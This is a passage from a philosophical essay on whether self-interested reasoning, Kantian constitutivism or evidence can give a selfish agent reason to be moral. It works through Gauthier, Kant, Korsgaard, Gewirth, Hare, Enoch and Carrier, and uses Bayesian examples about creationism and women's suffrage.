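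The formula treats r as fixed, much as Jane treats the chance that Brian has to deliver pizza. But if everyone is deciding what kind of person to be, r depends on what they decide. If nobody else is a constrained maximiser, Carl gains nothing by becoming one, because he has nobody to cooperate with. Gauthier claims that a population of constrained maximisers would be stable, and compares this with the biologist Robert Trivers's claim about animals that return favours. But a population of cheats would be stable too. The argument thus gives selfish people a reason to preserve trust where it exists, but doesn't show how they could create it.

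### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Suppose Carl has become a constrained maximiser, and this time Nadia posts first. The telescope arrives before he has sent the golf clubs. Carl would now get 1 by keeping them and 2/3 by sending them. Becoming a constrained maximiser may have been a good idea, but why should he act like one now?

Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally. In one example, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while. He then says that he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. The robber realises that threats are useless against him. Taking the drug was rational, but the man's behaviour under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, it may be irrational for Carl to send the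 clubs even if it was rational to become someone who sends them.

Gauthier replies that we should judge acts by the dispositions they express. If it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, it is rational to act like one. A defender might add that the drug prevents the man from reasoning, whereas Carl can explain why he keeps his word.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, objects that this reply depends on what the disposition is. It might be something like a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, which makes Carl send the clubs whatever he prefers by then. But the disposition has served its purpose once the telescope arrives, and from then on Carl would profit more from the disposition to cheat. If he can change his disposition, Gauthier's own principle seems to require it. If he can't, MacIntosh thinks Carl has rationally caused himself to behave irrationally, which was Parfit's original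 point.

Alternatively, Carl may have come to want to keep faith with people who keep faith with him. If this is worth more than 1/3 to him, sending the clubs is worth more than 1, so he does what he most wants by sending them. MacIntosh prefers this interpretation, but points out that Carl is then no longer constraining his pursuit of what he wants.

On this interpretation, instrumental reasoning could give Carl a reason to acquire a new final preference. That would connect rationality to what people ultimately want, but only in a limited way. Someone who takes up running for his health may come to love it for its own sake, but he hasn't discovered that it was irrational not to love running. Carl may also be unable to acquire a preference just because it would benefit him. MacIntosh quotes Gauthier as expecting that society will help by teaching people to feel guilty when they cheat.

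Gauthier later gave up the view that a rational act must maximise the agent's own payoff, as Hurley describes in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of a 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays. He came to think instead that rational people look for Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. He found it implausible that two people could be perfectly rational and still miss out on benefits they could have had without making anyone worse off. Carl and Nadia miss out in this way if both keep their property.

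But the outcome in which Carl keeps both the clubs and the telescope is also Pareto-optimal, since every other outcome is worse for him. Gauthier can exclude it because he wants people to find an outcome that is fair and better for both of them than mutual distrust. Carl may ask why he should want that, now that he has the telescope.

One possible answer comes from Gauthier's comparison of morality with friendship. Someone who helps his friends only when it benefits him isn't really a friend, so he misses the benefits of friendship. Gauthier thinks the benefits of a moral life are likewise available only to people who treat a promise as a reason in itself. This may persuade Carl to become such a person if he can, but it is less clear why it should persuade him to send the clubs if he has only been pretending to be one.

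### People with nothing to offer

A starving family can't reward Carl for giving £100 or punish him for keeping it. They aren't in a prisoner's dilemma with him, because there is no arrangement between them that Carl would prefer to keeping his money. So even if Gauthier is right about Nadia, his argument gives Carl no reason to help the family.

Gauthier's account of fairness also depends on what people can contribute. Under his principle of "minimax relative concession", a person's concession is the share of their possible gain that they give up, and the fair agreement makes the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose Carl could earn £100 a week alone, Nadia could earn £300, and together they could earn £600. If each values money in proportion to its amount, they should split the extra £200 equally, which leaves Carl with £200 and Nadia with £400. If Carl added nothing to what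 Nadia could earn alone, they would have no extra money to split.

Gauthier accepts much of this result. He concedes in *Morals by Agreement* that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He does criticize the powerful on behalf of people who contribute. Hurley quotes him as complaining that in most societies an elite group of men takes the largest share of the benefits, which is neither efficient nor fair.

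He also thinks that people who want to cooperate must not gain by making others worse off. If this rule covered the starving family, it would forbid Carl from stealing their food. It wouldn't require him to send them any, because they would be just as hungry if he had never existed.

Carl might have an indirect reason to help. If most people were like Ruth and refused to deal with anyone who ignored a famine, he would have to donate something to keep doing business with them. But the family's protection would then depend on the compassion of people like Ruth, and Gauthier hoped to do without compassion.

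### Piper on where the morality comes from

In *Instrumentalism, Objectivity, and Moral Justification*, Piper (1986) argues that every attempt to justify morality as the best means to whatever ends people have either fails to be a moral justification or already assumes moral limits on those ends.

Courtesy serves almost any end. You lose little by being polite, you can vent your irritation in private, and you never know whose help you may need. So nearly everyone has a reason to be courteous, including someone who charms his colleagues to collect political favours and ruin his enemies. His reason is that courtesy helps him ruin people, and that doesn't justify it morally.

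We could avoid this by considering only people with decent ends. Giving your money away makes sense if you care more about ending a famine than about expensive tastes or your children's education. But the argument then gives no reason to anyone who doesn't. Piper calls such an action a "shrinking means", because it serves fewer people's ends as we restrict which ends count. We might tell Carl that he ought to care about the famine, but he will want to know why, and the answer has to appeal to something he already wants.

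Piper adds that once we restrict the ends in this way, instrumental rationality no longer helps justify the action, because the goodness of the ends already does. On this view, handing out leaflets would also be justified if it helped the starving, even if it helped them less than money would. Piper's claim seems too strong, because Ruth's concern for the starving gives her a reason to choose the more efficient charity. But Piper is right that efficiency can't explain why Ruth should have that concern.

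Gauthier could reply that he lets his egoist maximise whatever he likes, and tries to derive limits only on how people pursue their ends. He can therefore admit that promise-keeping is useful to villains. Two burglars who always share the loot fairly are better off for trusting each other, but a defender of a morality of mutual benefit has to explain separately why they shouldn't rob anyone.

Piper's suspicion seems more justified about the starting point of Gauthier's bargains. Gauthier has to explain why a strong man who could rob his neighbour should begin by promising not to make him worse off. He argues that people won't willingly keep a bargain that reflects past coercion. He imagines masters who free their slaves in exchange for a promise to go on serving. Once the masters can no longer use force, the former slaves have no reason to serve. This gives the masters a selfish reason to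 offer better terms, but only if they can't easily go on using force. If they can, Gauthier needs some other reason to call the bargain unfair, and that reason seems to be a moral one.

### Sidgwick's dualism

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that two principles are equally evident on reflection. The first is that each of us has reason to seek our own greatest happiness. The second is that one person's happiness matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view, so we have reason to promote everyone's. He called this the dualism of practical reason. On his view, Carl has reason to keep his £100 if that will make him happiest, and also has reason to give it away because it will do more good elsewhere.

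Sidgwick tried to argue the egoist into impartiality. If Carl says his happiness is good in itself, not merely good for him, he needs to explain why the family's happiness isn't just as good. But Carl can avoid this argument by claiming only that he has reason to pursue his own happiness. Sidgwick admitted he couldn't refute someone who stopped there, since the difference between oneself and other people is real and important.

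Gauthier also accepts the self-interested half of Sidgwick's dualism but not the impartial half. He considers a proposal to dispose of nuclear waste in the Antarctic instead of the county where he lives. If this improves his chances of survival, he has a reason to prefer it. He thinks other people have such a reason only if the Antarctic site improves their own chances too. He rejects the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that nothing can be good for one person only, which would imply that everyone else shares his reason.

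Sidgwick saw that duty and self-interest usually favour the same actions. Honest people generally do well, and helping others can be a pleasure. But most people feel far more sympathy for their family and friends than for strangers, so he doubted that this pleasure would make up for every sacrifice that morality requires. A God who rewarded the good and punished the wicked would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick didn't think we could assume that such a God exists just because it would make ethics more coherent. Without that assurance, he concluded, reason supports both sides when duty and self-interest conflict, and a non-rational impulse has to settle the choice. Carl's impulse would lead him to keep the £100.

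## Can morality be derived from what every rational agent must accept?

Gauthier's bargains give Carl a reason to treat people well only if they have something he wants. Immanuel Kant and several later philosophers tried to remove this condition. Whatever Carl wants, he performs actions, such as buying bus tickets, swapping golf clubs and keeping his £100. If everyone who acts is committed to a principle from which moral requirements follow, Carl can't reject those requirements without contradicting himself.

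Philosophers now call this strategy constitutivism, because the principle is supposed to be constitutive of agency, as the rules of chess are of chess. Someone who moves his rook diagonally whenever he likes isn't playing chess at all. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists have to show both that moral norms follow from what it is to be an agent and that we can't help being agents. They also have to leave room for wrongdoing. If telling a single lie stopped someone from being an agent, we couldn't blame them for it. Constitutivists can reply that only someone who systematically ignores the norms stops being an agent, just as a chess player can make one illegal move and still be playing.

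### Kant and the lying promise

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished two kinds of imperative, or command of reason. A hypothetical imperative tells you to do something because an end of yours requires it, as in "If you want to see your sister, catch the bus." You can escape the command by giving up the end. A categorical imperative would bind you whatever your ends were. Kant thought there was only one, though he stated it in several ways. The best-known version is that you should act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "When I'm bored, I'll ring a friend to cheer myself up."

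Kant applies the test to a man who is short of money.

1. The man's maxim is "When I need money, I'll borrow it and promise to pay it back, though I know I never will."
2. He imagines a world in which everyone who needs money acts on this maxim, as if by a law of nature.
3. In that world nobody would believe such promises. Lenders would laugh at them.
4. So he couldn't get money by making one. He can't consistently will both that everyone acts on his maxim and that he gets his loan by acting on it.

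Kant objects that the man relies on other people not doing what he is doing. He isn't warning him that the lie will damage public trust, since one lie hardly affects it. Most of us also think of promises as more than a useful practice to support. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if I have promised to drive you to the airport, my reason to do so is just as strong even if breaking my promise would somehow cause five other people to keep theirs.

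Another of Kant's examples, which could be about Carl, is a man who is doing well, sees other people struggling and asks what it has to do with him. He won't rob them, but he won't help them either. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone lived like this, so the maxim doesn't defeat itself as the liar's does. But he thinks the man can't will it as a law, because he may need help himself one day and would have left himself no hope of getting it.

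Sidgwick objected that a very independent man might prefer any hardship to accepting help, and that a strong man might calculate that he would gain overall if nobody helped anybody. Barbara Herman replied on Kant's behalf that people have some ends they can't give up, such as staying alive, and can't be sure of achieving them alone. That would give Carl a reason to want help to be available. It would give him a reason to help others only if he must will the same law for everyone.

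Kant argues that a command that binds people whatever they want can't get its content from anything they want. All that remains is the idea of a law, which holds for everybody, so the command can only be to act on maxims that could be laws for everybody. But Carl could accept a principle that holds for everybody and still fail Kant's test. Suppose he thinks that each person has reason to pursue whatever that person cares about. He applies this equally to himself and others, but he doesn't have to want others to act on it. A chess player can think that her opponent ought to take her queen and still hope that he doesn't see the move. Many scholars think Kant himself gave up the derivation in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he calls our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason".

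The test also gives odd results. Someone who swims at six in the morning because the pool is empty couldn't achieve his purpose if everyone did the same, but he isn't doing anything wrong. And the man who needs money might pass if his maxim were to make lying promises only to people with a particular name and occupation. Kantians answer that the test applies to the principle he is really acting on, and he would lie to other people too. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the swimmer's case.

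### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard tries to fill the gap in Kant's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts with any end a person values and keeps asking what makes it worth pursuing. Applied to Carl, her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Carl wants to visit his sister. Unlike a dog, he can step back from this desire and ask whether it gives him a reason to go.
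2. He decides that it does, because he is her brother. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity, meaning a description under which he values himself and finds his life worth living.
3. He can also ask why being a brother should matter. He might stop caring about it, but he couldn't give up every identity of this kind, because he would then have no reason to do anything.
4. He needs some such identity because he is a creature who can't act without reasons. This is what Korsgaard means by his humanity. So if he treats any of his reasons as real, he must value his own humanity.
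5. Other people's humanity is no different from his, so he must value theirs as well.

One can resist this argument at step 4. Even if things matter only because people like Carl value them, it doesn't follow that Carl must think he matters himself. Someone can confer a status without having it, as an unmarried registrar does when marrying a couple.

Step 5 is more important because it brings in other people. Even if Carl values his own humanity, this may be like his affection for his sister, which gives him reasons to visit her but gives Nadia none. Korsgaard replies that reasons can't be private in this way. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language that only one person could understand. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, each treats the other's commitments as considerations that both must deal with. Similarly, if you are tormenting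 a stranger and she asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you can't hear her words as mere noise. Korsgaard thinks that by understanding her, you already acknowledge that she gives you a reason to stop.

But a reason may be "public" either because other people can understand it or because it counts for them too. Carl understands why starving people want food and could predict what they would do to get it. Wittgenstein's argument, if it is sound, supports only the claim that others must be able to understand our reasons. The student and the teacher do treat each other's commitments as reasons, but they both want to meet. When Carl and Nadia arrange their swap, he may take her holidays into account just as he does the post office's opening hours.

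In a commentary printed in the same book, G. A. Cohen brought up a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. His practical identity seems to give him obligations to do horrible things. Korsgaard accepts that in a sense he has these obligations, but says that if he reflected further, he would find a deeper obligation to give up this identity, because it conflicts with the value of humanity. But if the argument fails to show that valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing his victims' humanity, further reflection need not lead him to leave the Mafia.

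### Gewirth on what agents need

Alan Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) requires only that Carl acts for purposes, not that he finds his life worth living. Gewirth asks what someone who acts for purposes must accept from his own point of view.

1. "I am doing this for a purpose that I consider good." Carl need not think it morally good. He only has to think it worth acting for.
2. "To achieve this or almost any other purpose, I need freedom and well-being." Freedom here means controlling what one does without being forced, and well-being includes life, health and the other general conditions of successful action.
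3. "So I must have freedom and well-being."
4. "So other people ought not to take them from me. I have a right to them."
5. "I have this right because I am an agent with purposes."
6. "So every agent with purposes has the same right."

Gewirth calls his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each of us to respect our own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people our actions affect. He calls these rights "generic" because they protect what people need for action in general.

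Carl might object to step 5 by saying that he has the right because he is unusually clever, or because he is Carl. But then he would have to admit that he would have no right to his freedom if he were stupid or somebody else, even though he would need it just as much. If he has the right because of what he needs as an agent, it is hard to see how he could deny it to other agents.

The weak point is the move from needing something to having a right to it. A goalkeeper needs to keep the ball out of the net. She may shout "It mustn't go in!" and do everything she can to stop it, but she doesn't think the striker is violating her rights by shooting, or that he has any reason not to shoot. Carl could regard thieves and kidnappers the same way. Alasdair MacIntyre's related objection in *After Virtue* (1981) was that rights depend on socially established rules, and that claiming a right without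 them would be like presenting a cheque in a society that has no money.

Gewirth replies that if Carl doesn't think others ought to leave him free, he must think they may interfere with him, which contradicts his claim that he must have his freedom. Bernard Williams answered in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that Carl doesn't have to make any rules for other people. If he doesn't tell them that they ought not to interfere, he isn't thereby giving them permission, since he may intend to stop them himself.

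Gewirth also says that the right in step 4 is at first only prudential, meaning that Carl claims it because of his own needs. But then the same reasoning would show only that other people are entitled, from their point of view, to demand freedom and well-being for themselves. Carl can agree that the starving family has every reason to demand food, but nothing he has accepted so far makes their demand a reason for him.

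If Gewirth could close this gap, his principle would protect people whom Gauthier's bargains leave out. Gewirth argues that we must sometimes help people as well as refrain from harming them. For example, we must throw a drowning man a rope if we can do so without losing anything comparable ourselves. The family needs food to act, and Carl can give up £100 without losing anything comparable, so he would owe them the money.

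### Hare's universal prescriptions

R. M. Hare was also inspired by Kant, but he begins with the meaning of moral words instead of the nature of action. In *How to Decide Moral Questions Rationally*, he says that moral philosophers have gone wrong by assuming that we can use reason only to discover facts. Hume's argument that desires can't be contrary to reason starts from the same assumption. Anyone who accepts it has to conclude either that there are moral facts or that moral thinking isn't rational. Hare rejects both conclusions because he thinks we can also reason about what to prescribe.

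Hare has independent objections to moral facts. Suppose people in the south of a country use "wrong" to mean "not maximising pleasure", while northerners don't. If the southerners' moral view were true by definition, a northerner who moved south and learned the local usage would also have to change his moral opinions. Hare thinks appeals to moral intuition fail too. Someone brought up in India may be convinced that eating meat is wrong, and someone brought up in Europe may be just as convinced that it isn't. We can't use these convictions to tell which of them had the better moral education, because that education produced them.

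For Hare, calling an act wrong means prescribing that people avoid it in all cases exactly like this one, whoever is in each position. Suppose I am strong and want to take food from other people's plates. I could easily prescribe that I should do it, but I won't prescribe that everyone in such a position should, because that includes cases where I am the weaker person and someone takes my food.

Hare derives utilitarianism from this. If I have to prescribe for every position, I have to count everyone's preferences, including my own, equally, "strength for strength". Suppose Carl's preference for keeping his £100 has a strength of 10, and the family's preference for being fed has a strength of 50. If Carl asks what he can prescribe for both positions, the family's preference outweighs his. Harsanyi needed a separate principle of impartiality to get equal weights, but Hare thinks impartiality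 is part of what "ought" means. Like Harsanyi, he has to assume that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences.

Hare himself discussed the most famous difficulty in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He imagined a Nazi who thinks that all Jews should be killed, and who sincerely adds that he should be killed too if he turns out to be Jewish. This man prescribes universally and accepts the consequences for himself. Hare called such people fanatics. He admitted that his argument couldn't move them, but thought very few existed, since most Nazis would change their minds if they found out they were Jewish.

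In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to improve on this by arguing that someone who fully understood what the victims' suffering was like for them would form an equally strong preference not to suffer like that in their place. The fanatic could then keep his view only if his wish for their deaths were stronger than their combined wishes to live. Hare thought this would never happen in practice. But if it did, his theory would imply that the fanatic was right, which suggests that something is wrong with the theory. The fanatic may also deny that his ideal is just another preference to be weighed against the rest.

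Carl can escape Hare's argument without being a fanatic. Hare says that the requirement to judge similar cases alike is "written into the concept of morality" and into words like "ought", so it binds people who make moral judgments. If Carl says that nobody has a duty to help strangers, Hare can ask him whether he would say so if he were the one starving. But if Carl just says "I'm keeping my money", he hasn't made a moral judgment, so Hare can't accuse him of misusing one. Hare conceded in *Moral Thinking* that someone who never makes moral judgments isn't inconsistent.

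### Why be an agent?

Even if a philosopher derived morality from the nature of agency, Carl could ask why he should care about being an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, makes this objection on behalf of a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency, such as Korsgaard's proposed aim of constituting oneself as a unified person. The shmagent replies that we can classify him however we like, and that if he can't perform actions without that aim, he is happy to perform "shmactions" instead.

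Enoch argues that the rules of an activity give us reasons only if we already have a reason to take part in it. The rules of chess determine how I may move my knight, but they don't give me a reason to play. Standards for objects are similar. Ferrero points out in *Constitutivism, Moral* that we may have good reason to destroy a perfect knife if somebody is using it as a weapon. So we can know what makes something a good knife, or a good agent, without yet knowing what to do about it.

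Ferrero answers Enoch by arguing that agency differs from chess. We can stop playing chess and think about whether to start again, but we are still acting as agents when we do this. When we ask whether to be agents, we are also acting as agents, because we are looking for reasons. Someone can leave agency by killing himself, but he has to decide on it and carry it out as an agent. Some things really are indifferent to reasons, but they don't ask for any, so one that happened to make the same sounds as Enoch's shmagent would pose no challenge.

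Enoch suggests that someone who can't opt out of agency might still take part half-heartedly, without accepting its aims as his own. A man forced to play chess at gunpoint, for example, might make legal moves without caring whether he wins. Ferrero replies that this man is only pretending to play chess, but that no one can merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is itself something one does intentionally.

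David Velleman defends a different account, on which all action aims at what makes sense to the agent. Velleman (2014), *Responses to Critics*, gives the example of someone who is sobbing uncontrollably, gets hold of herself, and then settles down to have a good cry. Her crying is now an action, because she sees that it makes sense in her situation and is guided by this. If the shmagent asks why he should have the aim Velleman describes, he is asking for something that would make sense of having it, so he already has it. Velleman adds that having it does make sense, because it helps us to understand ourselves.

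It isn't obvious that an aim is worth having just because it meets its own standard. An astrologer could cast a horoscope for astrology and get a favorable result. Velleman can answer that we can give up astrology but not the aim of making sense of ourselves. But we may be unable to give up an aim and still have no reason to be glad we have it.

Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists don't need to find a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency may give an agent reasons to act even if she has no reason to be one. This seems right in principle. A woman who had no reason to become a mother still has reasons to feed her child.

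So Enoch's objection doesn't seem decisive. But Ferrero deliberately leaves aside whether any particular norms can be derived from agency, which is what matters for Carl. Carl plans, weighs considerations and explains himself when asked. If agency requires only that, he can't escape it, but he doesn't need to, because he can do all of it while ignoring the famine. According to Clark, Velleman first explains how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality. Someone could accept the first part and still doubt the second, because a cruel man's cruelty may make perfect sense to him. To derive moral requirements from agency, one has to assume that agents must value humanity, claim rights or prescribe universally, and Carl can reject each of these and still act.

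*Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy* (2019) raises the further worry that appeals to the inescapability of agency leave us alienated from the moral norms we are supposed to follow. If a passer-by asked why he should pull a child out of a pond, it would be strange to tell him that he can't stop being an agent, because we would expect the answer to mention the child.

### Carrier's moral facts

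Carrier (2025), in *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes*, tries to derive morality from rational agency without categorical imperatives. His immediate aim is to show that moral facts don't depend on God. He argues:

1. Moral facts are the imperatives that supersede all other imperatives.
2. For any rational agent, there are always some true hypothetical imperatives that supersede all others.
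3. So for any rational agent, there are always moral facts.

Carrier thinks an imperative that served none of an agent's goals would give her no reason to obey it. He argues that even Kant's imperatives depend on a desire, because Kant tries to motivate people with the thought of a "greater inner worth" of their own person. On Carrier's view, what you ought to do is what you would do if you knew the relevant facts and reasoned about them without fallacy. The details depend on your situation. He says, for example, that murder wouldn't be wrong in a world where people who were killed always got up again at once, cured of all their illnesses.

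The argument may be valid, but premise 1 changes what the conclusion means. People ordinarily wonder whether they have most reason to do what is morally right. Carrier's definition rules this question out, because whatever a person has most reason to do counts as moral for that person. If a fully informed Carl would still rather keep his £100, then he morally ought to keep it. Carrier largely accepts this. He says it is "analytically possible" that only selfishness is moral, and in the comments under his blog post about the paper, he adds that his thesis would stand even if moral facts were different for every individual. An instrumentalist could agree that each person has something he ought to do above all, given his goals, but wouldn't call it morality.

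Carrier thinks the moral facts will turn out to favour compassion and honesty. He says every rational agent has the goal of being rational, and that this leads to the goal of finding out what is worth preferring, and then to living in the way that brings the most joy and the least misery. But the goal of being rational depends on other desires. Carrier explains in the comments that anyone with any desire needs to be rational to satisfy it reliably. When a reader objected that rationality is a method and not a goal, Carrier replied that a surgeon ought to sterilise her instruments, even though that is only a method. This is true, but she sterilises them to keep her patients alive, and would stop if it made no difference. Edna likewise needs to be rational to find acorns. Her preference for rationality is instrumental, and it gives her no reason to want joy or a clear conscience unless these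 lead to more acorns.

Carl does care about his own life, so Carrier has more to say to him. One argument is that if you become the sort of person you hate, consistency requires you to hate yourself. This is a good point if Carl hates people who ignore the starving, but he may hate only the neighbours who ignored his own family, and he hasn't done that. Carrier also cites research suggesting that psychopaths tend to be unhappy. But Carl isn't obviously a psychopath, since he is fond of his sister, so Carrier would need other evidence that ignoring a distant famine makes people like him miserable.

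Carrier's other main argument comes from computer models of repeated dealings. He says the most successful strategy in these models is to start by cooperating, punish those who cheat but sometimes forgive them, and give up on people who keep cheating. He thinks reasonable, compassionate and honest people will follow this strategy most reliably. Like Gauthier's bargains, the strategy gives Carl no reason to help the starving family, though it may well be good advice for dealing with colleagues and neighbours.

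In the same comments, Carrier discusses rational creatures whose needs conflict with ours. He usually expects them to compromise with us, because both sides would gain from it. But he imagines intelligent ants that could survive only by eating people, and concludes that if no compromise were possible, total war would be the only rational course. He thinks such cases will hardly ever arise. If one did, though, each side would be doing what it morally ought to do, the ants by eating us and we by exterminating them.

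## If evidence refutes creationism, can it refute a moral view?

Carl can plan, bargain and explain himself without accepting any moral principle. But he may also believe that he owes nothing to strangers. If the evidence counts against that belief, then whatever he wants, he is making the same kind of mistake as someone who thinks the earth is flat.

Some people would reply that evidence can't count against a moral belief, because the rules for weighing evidence have nothing to do with morality. But they also have nothing to do with biology, which suggests an argument:

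1. The rules of good belief contain nothing about the origin of species.
2. Yet anyone who follows them, and has the evidence that biologists have, should reject creationism.
3. So good reasoning can require a conclusion on a subject that its rules contain nothing about.
4. So the fact that the rules contain nothing about morality doesn't show that they support no moral conclusion.

This argument is sound, but it only removes an objection. The rules of good belief also contain nothing about whether liquorice tastes nice, and no evidence would show that people who dislike it are mistaken. Once we know who likes liquorice, there is nothing left to find out. The argument doesn't show whether moral claims are more like claims about species or claims about liquorice.

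The evidence for evolution makes it likely that evolution happened but doesn't entail it, as Christianity Today's *Dennett's Dangerous Idea, Part 2* (1996) points out in defending an argument for a designer. So even if no description of how things are entails a claim about how they ought to be, it doesn't follow that evidence can't refute a moral view.

### The odds on separate creation

Bayes' theorem tells us how to revise a belief when we get new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

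odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. In *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, Sober and Steel (2015) use it to measure how strongly a shared trait favours common ancestry over separate ancestry. If the ratio is 1, the trait favours neither.

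Suppose Miriam grew up among creationists and thinks it nine times more likely that God created each kind of living thing separately than that they all descend from common ancestors. Then she learns that a human hand, a bat's wing, a porpoise's fin and a horse's leg share the same framework of bones, and later that nearly all living things use the same genetic code. For illustration, suppose each of these facts is 100 times more likely if common descent is true than if separate creation is.

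| What Miriam has learned | Odds on separate creation | Probability of separate creation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The shared bones | 9 to 100 | 8.3% |
| The shared bones and the shared code | 9 to 10,000 | 0.09% |

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the two facts are independent, meaning that whichever hypothesis is true, learning about the bones doesn't make the shared code more or less likely. If Miriam counted the bat's wing and the porpoise's fin as two separate discoveries, she would probably be counting some of her evidence twice.

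Some similarities are much weaker evidence than this. Whales and fish have much the same shape, but Darwin thought this was almost no evidence that they are related, because the shape suits anything that swims. Sober and Steel show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the likelihood ratio for two closely related species is about 1/p, where p is the chance that a species would have the trait anyway. The ratio is about 100 for a trait that one species in a hundred would have, but only about 2 for a trait that half of them would have.

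A writer on The Panda's Thumb (2010), a blog about evolution, expected creationists to reply that God would have made species with exactly these patterns. If so, the patterns are as likely on creationism as on common descent, and the ratio is 1. According to a review of his book *Evidence and Evolution* (2008), Sober thinks we can't analyse creationism in terms of likelihoods, because it makes no predictions. Miriam's calculation therefore works only for a version of creationism specific enough to make the shared bones and code surprising.

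But Miriam can't save her belief just by adding that God wanted these patterns. Suppose that common descent makes the observed pattern certain, and that before looking, Miriam had no reason to expect a creator to choose it over any of 9,999 others. Then the hypothesis that God created species separately and chose this exact pattern should have started with a ten-thousandth of the odds she gave to creation in general, or 9 to 10,000. The evidence doesn't change those odds, because this hypothesis and common descent both fit it perfectly. Her original hypothesis would have ended up at the same odds once she saw the evidence.

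### Creationists who reason well

Miriam should reject creationism only because she has learned about the bones and the code. If she had heard of neither, and had good reason to start with odds of 9 to 1 in its favor, she could reasonably remain a creationist.

The philosopher John Wilkins defends many real creationists in this way in *Are creationists rational?* He uses Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which accounts for people's limited time, information and opportunity to reflect. On his blog, Evolving Thoughts, Wilkins describes creationism as the outcome of a series of "fast and frugal" inferences rather than a rejection of reason. In *The Salem Region*, he gives the example of believing what the leading figures in your community believe, since they have at least survived with those beliefs so far.

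*The Rationality of Science and the Rationality of Faith* (2001) similarly distinguishes what is rational given a person's own evidence from what is rational given the evidence generally available. A small child whose parents tell her about Santa Claus ought to believe them, because they are the most reliable people she knows. Linus, in the comic strip *Peanuts*, has no such excuse for believing in the Great Pumpkin, because nobody he trusts has told him about it and it fails to appear every Halloween.

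If there is evidence about morality, the same must be true of moral beliefs. Carl might reasonably think that he owes strangers nothing if everyone he had reason to trust had told him so. His belief could still be false, and other people could have evidence against it.

The verdict also depends on where a person starts. If Miriam had begun with odds of a million to one on separate creation, the same two discoveries would have left her at 100 to 1, still 99% sure. Some educated creationists may be more like this. Wilkins cites a study of an Australian medical school where roughly 40% of new students were creationists, and six years of medical training made no significant difference. He suspects that some people tend to reason from principles they already accept, and so reject any result that conflicts with them. To show that such a student is irrational, we would have to produce enough further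 evidence to outweigh her starting odds, or explain why she shouldn't have started with those odds. We can do the first with creationism, because there are many more than two lines of evidence.

### Votes for women

Evidence plainly does bear on some moral views. Consider this argument:

1. People who can't reason properly about public affairs shouldn't vote.
2. Women can't reason properly about public affairs.
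3. So women shouldn't vote.

The doctor Almroth Wright relied on a claim like the second one in *The Unexpurgated Case Against Woman Suffrage* (1913). He thought that women judge on incomplete evidence, pay too much attention to individual cases, and accept as true whatever they find congenial. His own evidence was largely that men in all times and places had believed women inferior, and men may have accepted that belief because they found it congenial.

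Bertrand Russell had already answered a similar argument by the lawyer A. V. Dicey, who feared bringing "feminine emotion" into politics. In *Anti-Suffragist Anxieties*, Russell pointed out that women already sat on education committees and administered poor relief, and that they made their decisions on practical and economic grounds, as men did. Men could also be swept away by panics and religious revivals. To learn from history whether women's suffrage is harmful, we have to compare societies without it to societies with it, and by then some societies had it.

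We can work out how much such evidence should change someone's moral view. Let F be the claim that women can't reason properly about public affairs, and M the claim that they shouldn't vote. Then:

P(M) = P(M | F) × P(F) + P(M | not F) × P(not F)

Suppose Arthur, a voter in 1913, thinks F is 80% likely. He is 95% sure that women shouldn't vote (M) if F is true, but only 10% sure if F is false. His confidence in M should be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 78%. He then learns how women have performed in public office, and their record is 20 times more likely if F is false than if it is true. His odds on F fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 20, so F is now about 17% likely. If this evidence bears on M only through F, his confidence in M should fall to 24%.

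So a moral view can become unreasonable for the same kind of reason as creationism. But Wright had other arguments, including that women couldn't back up their votes with physical force, so men might not obey laws passed with women's votes and foreign powers would lose respect for the country. Suppose Arthur believes this too, and is 90% sure that women shouldn't vote even if they reason perfectly well. Then his confidence in M starts at 94%, and the same evidence reduces it only to 91%.

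Arthur's fears about force also rest on factual claims, and a century of elections in which women have voted would reduce them. He could then claim instead that men are simply entitled to rule. If he would have opposed votes for women whatever the facts were, his claims about women's reasoning were never his real grounds. Russell noticed that some opponents just didn't want to be outvoted, and he saw "no weapon but moral exhortation" against them. Such a man may have no mistaken belief for the evidence to correct, only a desire to stay in charge, much as Carl just wants to keep his £100.

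### The principle in the background

Arthur changed his mind because he already accepted that whether people should vote depends on how well they reason. Without some such principle, he could not have inferred anything from women's competence in public office about whether they should vote. In *Can Moral Beliefs be Supported by Observation?*, Ballivian (2020) agrees that an observation can easily support a moral claim if we already accept a principle that connects the two. It is harder to say whether an observation can support a moral claim without such a principle. Ballivian doubts that scientific hypotheses need connecting principles of this kind.

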